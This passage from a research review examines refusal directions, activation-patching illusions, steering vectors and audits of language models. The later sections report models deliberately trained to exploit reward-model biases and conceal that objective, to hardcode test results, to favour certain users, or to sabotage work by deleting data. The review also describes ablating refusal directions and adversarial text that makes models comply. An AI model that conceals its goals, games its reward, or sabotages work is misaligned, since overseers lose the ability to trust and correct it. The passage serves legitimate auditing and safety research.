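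Two directions can pass the independence test, leaving each other unchanged, and still feed the same later component. All the searches also used the same example replies as targets, which the researchers had generated with the mean-difference direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

An optimised direction may also be one the model never uses. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for artificial text that would weaken the first independent direction when added to a harmful request. The text they found made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. But they had also searched for text that produced compliance. The result shows that an input can weaken the direction, and does not show whether refusals of ordinary requests depend on it.

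### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as an incomplete question or a task they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four involve requests that are unclear, cannot be answered, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The last kind comes from a benchmark that tests for excessive refusal.

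In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. Typical pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13 with a general safety direction and −0.06 with the excessive-refusal direction. Directions built from different samples of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.97 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

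The directions could still reflect the topics of the prompts. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. One rewrite raised the number of replies that cited the model's inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites shifted the replies as intended by 4 to 7 out of 50, and two did not. The type of refusal therefore shapes at least some of the directions, though the evidence is uneven.

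### Similar steering, different leftovers

Joad and colleagues steered each model along all 11 directions and measured how often it refused prompts it should refuse and how often it refused benign ones. They balanced the test so that the unedited model refused half of each. The ranges of refusal rates across the 11 directions in Gemma were as follows.

| Steering strength | Refused, should refuse | Refused, benign |
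|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At the highest strength, the model refused almost everything, whichever direction the researchers used, which is what they mean by a shared control knob. But any directions that push refusal to its maximum will look alike at that point. At strength 30, the safety directions produced many more benign refusals than most of the others, so the trade-off is only roughly similar across directions. The weakest steering also put benign refusals below their starting level of 50%, although the paper describes both rates as rising. One direction, the one for incomplete requests, failed altogether in Qwen and left both rates near 50%.

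The wording of the refusals depended much more on the direction. The researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady while steering it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. It answered that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. Across 25 prompts, all its refusals cited its own limits when it was steered along that direction, and safety or ethics when it was steered along the direction for inappropriate topics. A score that records only whether the model refused would not show this difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.25 had indistinguishable effects on behaviour but changed different internal features.

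The ablation results differed even on the yes-or-no score. Joad and colleagues ablated one safety direction in Gemma and tested the edited model on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which the unedited model had refused.

| Kind of request | Still refused |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Excessive-refusal benchmark | 4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
| General safety, two sets | 11% and 15% |
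| Incomplete | 34% |
| Unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities, treating the model as a person | 45% each |

Llama and Qwen showed broadly the same pattern, but their percentages are not strictly comparable with Gemma's because the prompts were ones Gemma had refused.

Refusal is the clearest case so far in which ablation reveals several directions that steering does not. Suppose a model refuses when s + c is at least 1, where s responds to harm and c to requests that the model can't fulfil. Adding 1 to either signal makes the model refuse an ordinary request, so a yes-or-no score can't distinguish them. Deleting s stops the model refusing harmful requests, but it still refuses impossible ones because those refusals depend on c.

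As with h₂ in the earlier cooperation example, a test can detect c only if it includes inputs that activate c. Arditi and colleagues ran their ablation only on harmful requests, so their test could not have detected the components that Joad and colleagues found.

### Could a shared core do most of the work?

A defender of the single-direction view could say that all 11 directions share a core that determines whether the model refuses, and that the rest of each direction affects only the wording. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They asked how many directions an experimenter needs to control refusal reliably. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction can both produce and suppress it, and adding more directions helps little.

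Refusal of harmful requests met this standard in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, so the result does not identify a single one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also studied refusals caused by an instruction to refuse every request, which even five directions together did not reliably control. The 2024 claim therefore holds in a narrower form, for safety refusals.

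A shared core would also explain why steering worked along such different directions. Suppose two category directions each lie at 45° to a core and have nothing else in common. Their cosine is then 0.5, typical of the values that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction moves the activations along the core by 71% of that direction's length, while ablating either removes only half of the core.

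That could account for a striking result: ablating the 11 category directions one at a time in Gemma never removed more than 14% of refusals on a mixed test set. This is not strong evidence for separate mechanisms, because if each kind of refusal ran through its own direction, ablating that direction should at least have stopped that kind. Ablating the direction for unanswerable requests removed fewer than 5% of refusals even among the four kinds of unclear or impossible request, which include unanswerable ones. The outcome also depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to build a direction. Two directions built from different samples of the same safety dataset removed 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals.

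Their most effective single directions are harder for the defender to explain. On prompts not used to build the directions, the best one for Gemma removed 97% of content-policy refusals but only 41% of refusals to unclear or impossible requests. For Qwen, the figures were 92% and 76%. If the best direction were the core, and the core decided every refusal, both figures should be close to 100%. The defender can reply that even the best direction only approximates the core and is skewed toward safety refusals.

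According to the paper's summary, these best results came from a direction drawn evenly from all 11 kinds, which would suggest that the kinds share a component. But in the paper's detailed tables, the best results came from directions built in other ways. The evenly mixed directions removed between 27% and 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. That is still better than most of the individual directions in Gemma, but it is weaker support for a shared component than the summary implies.

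### Looking for the core in a sparse autoencoder

Joad and colleagues looked for the core more directly with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered.

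Averaging the directions of the ten highest-ranked features gave a vector that steered refusal much as the original directions did. Random features had much weaker effects. The features selected for each kind could also closely reconstruct its original direction, with average cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97. The features therefore capture much of what the steering directions contain.

To measure overlap, the researchers compared the top 1,000 features for each kind. Two kinds shared between 731 and 977 of them, depending on the layer and the pair. Two random lists of that length would share about 61. Features common to all the kinds can still produce directions that are far from parallel, since each kind can weight them differently.

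However, the paper also reports that between 878 and 893 features appear on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. That can't be right, because any two lists must share at least the features common to all 11, and in each layer some pairs share fewer than 800. A list of 1,000 is also a hundred times longer than the list used for steering, and may include many features that hardly distinguish refusal from compliance. Most of the comparisons also used the same pool of benign prompts, which would make the lists more alike.

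So the analysis supports a large shared set of features but doesn't establish how much those features contribute to refusal. Deleting only the shared features would be a better test, but the paper reports no such experiment. If every kind of refusal disappeared, the defender would be largely right. If refusals of incomplete requests survived, the specialised features would have to do more than determine the wording.

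Other findings suggest that a complete account of refusal will need more than the core. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* cites a 2026 study by Prakash and others, who found refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that describing most of the variation in activations takes substantially more directions for excessive refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. This doesn't show that all those directions affect behaviour, but it does make ablating a single direction more likely to miss some that do.

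### A behaviour with several grounds

Refusal is a behaviour, not a goal. A model can refuse because a request is harmful, because it can't do the task or because it lacks information, and a refusal score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. None of the experiments tested whether the models favour some outcome across many decisions. They show that several internal signals can lead to one behaviour, but give no evidence of an undisclosed goal.

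Refusal is also separable from a model's representation of a request as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and others that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a manipulated prompt had stopped it from refusing. An edit that changes a model's behaviour may therefore leave intact the internal signals that would normally lead it to behave differently.

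## Edits that work through a pathway the network was not using

An edit can change a network's output by activating a part that does nothing in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens, and then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Wollschläger and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their optimised refusal direction was one the model never uses.

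### A direction made of two useless parts

They studied activation patching along a single direction v of length one. If h is the activation in the run being edited and g is the activation on some other input, the patch changes only the amount of h that lies along v:

h′ = h + (g·v − h·v)v

In this formula, the direction v sets both the size of the change, which is the difference between the two runs along v, and where in the network the change goes. This is a problem when one part of v sets the size and a different part sets where the change goes.

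The tiny network copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and then

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The input affects the output only through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ would strongly affect the output, but it is always 0. Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run on x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5).

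| Direction of the patch | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along v only because h₁ differs. The patch writes half of that difference into h₂, which has a weight of 2 in the output. The network therefore behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, even though h₃ still holds the 1 that it would normally pass on.

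Other common tests mislead in the same way. The component of h along this direction is exactly proportional to x, so the direction seems to represent the input. Adding the direction to h steers the output. Ablating it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, the same as ablating h₃. An analyst could reasonably report that the direction is both sufficient and necessary, even though the network never sends anything through h₂.

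### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

When GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The name mover heads read this signal a layer or two later. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction in the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after the MLP. The MLP compresses its hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. This let them repeat each patch using only the part of the direction that can affect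 later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this part by what the three name movers read. The figures are the percentage of the margin between the two names that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
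| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP normally carried the position signal, replacing all its activations should have moved the margin toward the wrong name, but it slightly strengthened the margin for the right one. As in the tiny network, most of the trained direction's effect depended on the part that nothing uses. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the separately computed direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive.

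They tested the directions on new names and new sentence templates, so the result does not depend on particular prompts. They also report that they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. A layer with random weights has not learned to pass on anything about names, so this is good evidence that a successful patch can come from the geometry of a layer alone.

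Makelov and colleagues think the residual stream is less prone to this problem, because everything a layer writes at a token has to pass through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch. Developers usually steer in the residual stream, and most of the refusal directions came from there, so the problem is less likely to affect those results than results from edits inside an MLP.

### Is it an illusion?

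Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, accept the geometry but reject the name. They regard such a result as a discovery about what the network can do. They point out that one can describe the tiny network as copying its input in two different ways, following the pattern x − x + x.

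Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels are arbitrary in the tiny network, where rotating the hidden values swaps the misleading direction and the genuine one. But they argue that GPT-2 is different. A similar rotation there would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate components, or else the MLP would have to contain two position signals that always cancel. Their results suggest that the same would have to be true of every MLP between two communicating components, which they find implausible.

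Wu and colleagues also argue that the test applied to GPT-2 would reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, the part of the h₃ direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone in the example above gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch, so only 20% of the effect remains. This calculation leaves the part at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one. Rescaling removes the shortfall, because the rescaled patch gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the shortfall worse.

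The rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction. With only one output, the readable part of every direction lies along the same line, so the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers and the two trained directions had clearly different results.

Wu and colleagues' experimental objections are stronger. The MLP patch made GPT-2 switch to the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that measuring the effect as a percentage of the margin can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the model's choice stays the same. But the average margin in this task is about 3.5 logits, so removing 46.7% of it is a shift of roughly 1.6 logits.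 Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters in a circuit where several components carry the same signal.

Makelov and colleagues also claimed to find illusory directions for factual recall. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only produce the second answer, and would probably not generalise to other facts. This objection weakens the results about facts but not the ones about names.

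The two groups still disagree about whether a pathway that the network could use, but ordinarily doesn't, belongs in an explanation of how it works. But neither would take the successful MLP edit as evidence that the network normally sends the signal that way, which is the point that matters most to an inspector. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patches in the residual stream switched the answer about 70% of the time, while patches in the MLP did so about 4% of the time. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

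### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Some edits change a network's weights permanently instead of its activations during one run. ROME, a method for rewriting facts in language models, adjusts one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a new answer. Makelov and colleagues found that an edit along one direction of the MLP's activations can often closely imitate ROME. When they removed the part of that direction that does not affect the MLP's output, almost none of the effect remained. An edit like ROME could therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

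This would explain a puzzling earlier result. Researchers had assumed that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It located each fact by causal tracing, which first adds noise to the subject of the prompt so that the model no longer produces the answer. In one example, the noise reduced the probability the model gave to Seattle as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

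They then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers. On average, the edits achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Many of the facts appeared to be stored well outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing result was stronger (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

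These last figures are less striking than they look, because nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Much of the variation that the choice of layer explains may come from failures at the last layer. Tracing was related to success when Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble tracing, though the choice of layer remained the better predictor. But if an edit to a fact works at almost any layer, a successful edit at one layer gives an inspector very little evidence about where the model stores the fact.

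### When a model does compute from the edited value

Hase and colleagues compared edits with a separate estimate of where a fact is stored. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested newer models more directly by examining what later computation does with an edited value. They began with a task designed so that an edit could reach a variable the model uses.

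Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at the token for this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from that activation, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited value. This happened on 80% of trials in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the next state changed to match.

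An ordinary steering demonstration includes nothing like that last step. A vector that only pushed the model toward one answer would have produced that answer whatever the next move was.

Shih and colleagues also steered this model with a *function vector*, a common kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of influential attention heads. In the first version of the task, the vector produced the target state on 64.3% of held-out examples, not far below the 80% from the targeted edit. But the two edits had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most about 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that stores the state. The researchers acknowledge that later layers might still convert the vector into a change of the stored state, but the vector's success alone doesn't show that they do.

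### Steering far outside the natural range

Most behaviours have no stored variable with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a weaker test for two ordinary language tasks. Qwen 2.5-7B had to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama 3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples, with either the correct answers or the same answers shuffled. They tried to make each model do the task even when the prompt's answers were shuffled.

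The reference edit replaced the activations at the last token with those from the correct prompt, at a chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models choose the correct answer on all 64 test prompts. Each other edit's score was the share of the reference edit's gain that it achieved, with gain measured as the shift in log-probability toward the correct answer.

| Edit to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
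|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So adding it does not put the activation at that layer into the state the model reaches when it does the task without steering.

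The one-layer patch may have failed because it changed only the last token. The examples earlier in the prompt were still shuffled, so later layers could read the wrong answers again. The model may also represent the task at other tokens or in several layers at once. Shih and colleagues studied a single task and layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so their results show how some effective steering works but not how often steering works this way.

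### What the controls rule out

An edit this large might change the answer whatever its direction. To test this, Shih and colleagues added other vectors of the same length.

| Vector, all at the same length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
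| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped, so neither its size nor its being a steering vector explains the effect. The natural change failed at the same length, so the steering vector is not just an exaggerated version of what the model does naturally.

Qwen responded about equally to every structured vector, given how widely the confidence intervals overlap. A vector built for another task made Qwen convert verbs to the past tense at least as well as the vector built for that purpose. The random direction did much less, so the size of the vector alone doesn't explain the effect, but the original vector's success is not evidence that it represents "past tense". The comparison with Llama doesn't show how the two model families differ in general, because the task and layer differed too.

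A steering vector might also mean something like "give the correct answer". Shih and colleagues tested this by letting two arbitrary labels stand for the answers, then swapping which label was correct while keeping the task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meaning of the labels on 93.3% of pairs, and Llama on 70.3%. A vector with that meaning should favour the other label after the swap. In Qwen, steering pushed toward the same label both times, by about 1.4 when that label was wrong and 0.8 when it was right. In Llama, it pushed toward one label when that label was wrong and did almost nothing when it was right.

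Llama's greater difficulty with the labels doesn't explain this, because the effect moved further from the correct answer when the researchers kept only the pairs that a model solved both ways. The control rules out a general signal for correctness, but the vectors could still be promoting particular words or kinds of words.

A further experiment tested whether the models quickly turned the added vector into a lasting internal state. In 14 cases across four tasks, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later layer. The subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. If the models had entered a self-sustaining state for the task soon after the edit, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction.

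### Many vectors with the same effect

The null-space argument of Venkatesh and Kurapath, that adding a vector the outputs ignore leaves the effect of steering unchanged, applies even when everything works as intended. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the sensitivity matrix J is (0, 2, 1). Adding any of these three vectors to h raises the output by exactly 2:

(0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2)

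The first direction points along the idle value h₂, the second is the misleading direction from the patching example, and the third lies along the route the network uses. No steering experiment could distinguish the three. Ablation would rule out the first, because h₂ is already 0 and deleting it changes nothing. Ablating either of the other two brings the output to 0, so ablation would not distinguish them.

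The argument depends on directions that have no effect at all, and those may be rare in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that all the later attention heads ignore. In practice, the claim is therefore that many directions have very little effect, and its strength depends on experimental evidence.

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to v and measured the difference in trait scores as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread. They counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. These small differences mean little unless steering itself changed the trait scores. They plot trait scores from zero strength upward and report that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but their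 tables of trait results compare only steered conditions with each other and give no effect size for steering against the unedited model.

The comparison between extraction methods has the same weakness. For sentiment in Llama, the mean-difference vector and the first principal component of the activations had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this their most striking case of equivalence. But if the mean-difference vector raised the sentiment score, a vector pointing substantially the opposite way should have tended to lower it. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the test would have been equally valid with that vector reversed.

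The paper does report a baseline for the logits, and it shows that the random vectors had a large effect. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%. The paper stresses that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did, with ratios between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are about equal in size and unrelated in direction, the ratio should be about 0.71, so the Qwen results are what ordinary random vectors should produce.

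Another experiment gave differences of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above the threshold. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. This explanation is doubtful because Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread, so a noisier classifier should normally make a given difference look smaller.

Shih and colleagues ran a related test with a vector nearly perpendicular to the steering vector but matched to have the same first-order effect on the answer. In Qwen, this vector produced 0.097 of the reference gain, compared with 0.544 for the steering vector. This suggests that vectors with the same first-order effect may have different effects at the strengths people use. Shih and colleagues treat the test as inconclusive because rounding errors exceeded the limit they had set in advance.

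Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86% to 94% of the activation space, based on how few directions varied across 200 prompts. But 200 prompts can show variation in at most 200 directions, even if the activations vary in more, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activations stay constant are the ones in which edits leave the output unchanged. In the tiny network, h₂ never varies, so this method would count it as inert, even though the output is more sensitive to h₂ than to either of the other hidden values.

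## Language models with a hidden objective planted for audit

Of the models discussed so far, only the maze network had a second goal that anyone knew to look for. Researchers can train such a goal into a model, keep it secret from the people who inspect the model, and see how many of them find it. They can then ask whether steering the model along a direction for an ordinary, disclosed trait would also have exposed the hidden goal.

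### An objective about the model's own training

The best-known case comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted in a chat model the objective of exploiting systematic errors in reward models, which developers use to train chat models. People rate a chat model's answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chat model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chat model can earn high scores for answers that people don't like.

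Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B using the same three stages. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote. They then trained it to prefer answers that acted on these biases. Last, they trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning. Automated questioning then almost never got it to mention the biases.

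Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues left five of the biases out of the second stage, so the model had been trained on documents about these biases but not on examples of exploiting them. It still exploited them more often after that stage. They take this as evidence that the model has an objective and not just a set of separate habits. The result could also mean that the model learned to behave the way its documents say language models behave. In either case, its training affects its answers in situations the training examples did not cover.

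### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams of people who did not know the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

Some of the evidence came from unusual ways of sampling text from the model. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model biases. When it continued a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing message. Both rates were close to zero on the replication.

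Auditors also examined the original model with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Joad and colleagues used on refusal. The autoencoder's training data included the invented documents, so an inspector without them could not have built the same tool. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues therefore tried a standard autoencoder on their replication. Among the 20 most active features at the start of the model's replies, they found one that was also active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or adding a decimal place.

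This suggests that the behaviours share an internal mechanism, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and had searched using prompts from the model's training data. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents repeat the audit of the original model. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers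 had also used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

None of these accounts reports a steering demonstration on a disclosed trait, so whether one would have exposed the objective can only be inferred. Suppose a developer steers the model toward politeness and reports a politeness score. If a recipe contains unwanted chocolate with and without steering, the politeness score won't measure it. The steering vector probably wouldn't capture it either, because polite and impolite answers would both contain it. Someone reading the transcripts might notice the chocolate, but would still have to connect it with the films and the decimal places.

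### AuditBench

*AuditBench* covers a much wider range of cases, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, and the researchers planted every behaviour in four ways. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations showing it. Within each half, they used either a weaker or a stronger method of training the models not to reveal their hidden behaviour when questioned.

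Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies. Others depend on the context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of geopolitics. Many are closer to habits than goals. For example, one model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real inspector would still have to work out which guess was correct. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

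| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| These three sampling methods without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
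| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The same sampling methods worked far better when a helper model generated varied prompts for them. Without the helper, the agent often failed to use the methods it had, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that read the model's activations could also produce evidence that the agent didn't know how to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

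### How steering did

*AuditBench* comes close to directly testing whether steering along an ordinary trait exposes a planted behaviour. The researchers built an honesty vector for each model from the difference in activations between an honest and a deceptive response. They added it at layer 40 and showed the agent the steered and unsteered replies side by side. The agent's success rate was 13 percentage points lower with this tool than with chat alone.

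The main problem was false confessions. Steering toward honesty made the models sound more forthcoming, but they often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those claims. A poorly chosen steering strength is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had already tuned it on 12 of the models, balancing how often the replies gave strong evidence of the true behaviour against how coherent they were.

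The researchers built a second vector, which did better, by comparing replies that began with words inviting a confession with replies that began blandly. It was one of the two strongest tools that used the models' internals, along with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But this vector was designed to elicit confessions, so we can infer little from its success about steering along an ordinary trait. The researchers also tried vectors for four personas (a pirate, a cartoon villain, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid one), but dropped them because they provided less evidence on the 12 development models.

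In *AuditBench*, steering for honesty made the agent less likely to find the planted behaviour. *AuditBench* did not test the more common demonstration, in which a developer steers a trait unrelated to the hidden behaviour and reports only how that trait changed. This would give an inspector less evidence than the agent had, so there is little reason to expect it to work better.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessing, the five tools that used the models' internals averaged a success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering was about 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models trained from examples with the weaker method, these tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger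 method, they averaged nearly 4 points worse than chat alone.

### Behaviours that need the right context

One of the behaviours shows why the choice of prompts matters. The model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, with the weaker method of training against confessing, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

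Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. Most of those tools used activations from 50 general prompts, none of which probably triggered the behaviour, like h₂ in the earlier cooperation example. When the model wrote the users' messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, at least in the versions with the weaker method of preventing confessions. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried different affiliations and saw the favouritism.

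A developer who steered this model's warmth in conversations with ordinary users would probably have seen nothing unusual. If a test user had claimed to work at Anthropic, the transcript might have contained evidence of the hidden objective, but not because of the steering edit.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its newer method worked on all seven *AuditBench* models that passed an initial check. The check tested whether 13 of the models clearly displayed their planted behaviours, with Qwen 3 14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference from the control had to be above 20 percentage points.

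That success rate isn't comparable with the 58% in *AuditBench*, because the paper that reports it had excluded the models with the weakest or least distinctive behaviour. An audit may also fail because there was little to find, if the planted behaviour rarely appears or appears almost as often in an ordinary model. *AuditBench* reports that all its Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained model, but this is a lower standard than the other paper's screening.

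### Saboteurs that did not hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and two were benign. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage, so this case is easier than the earlier ones.

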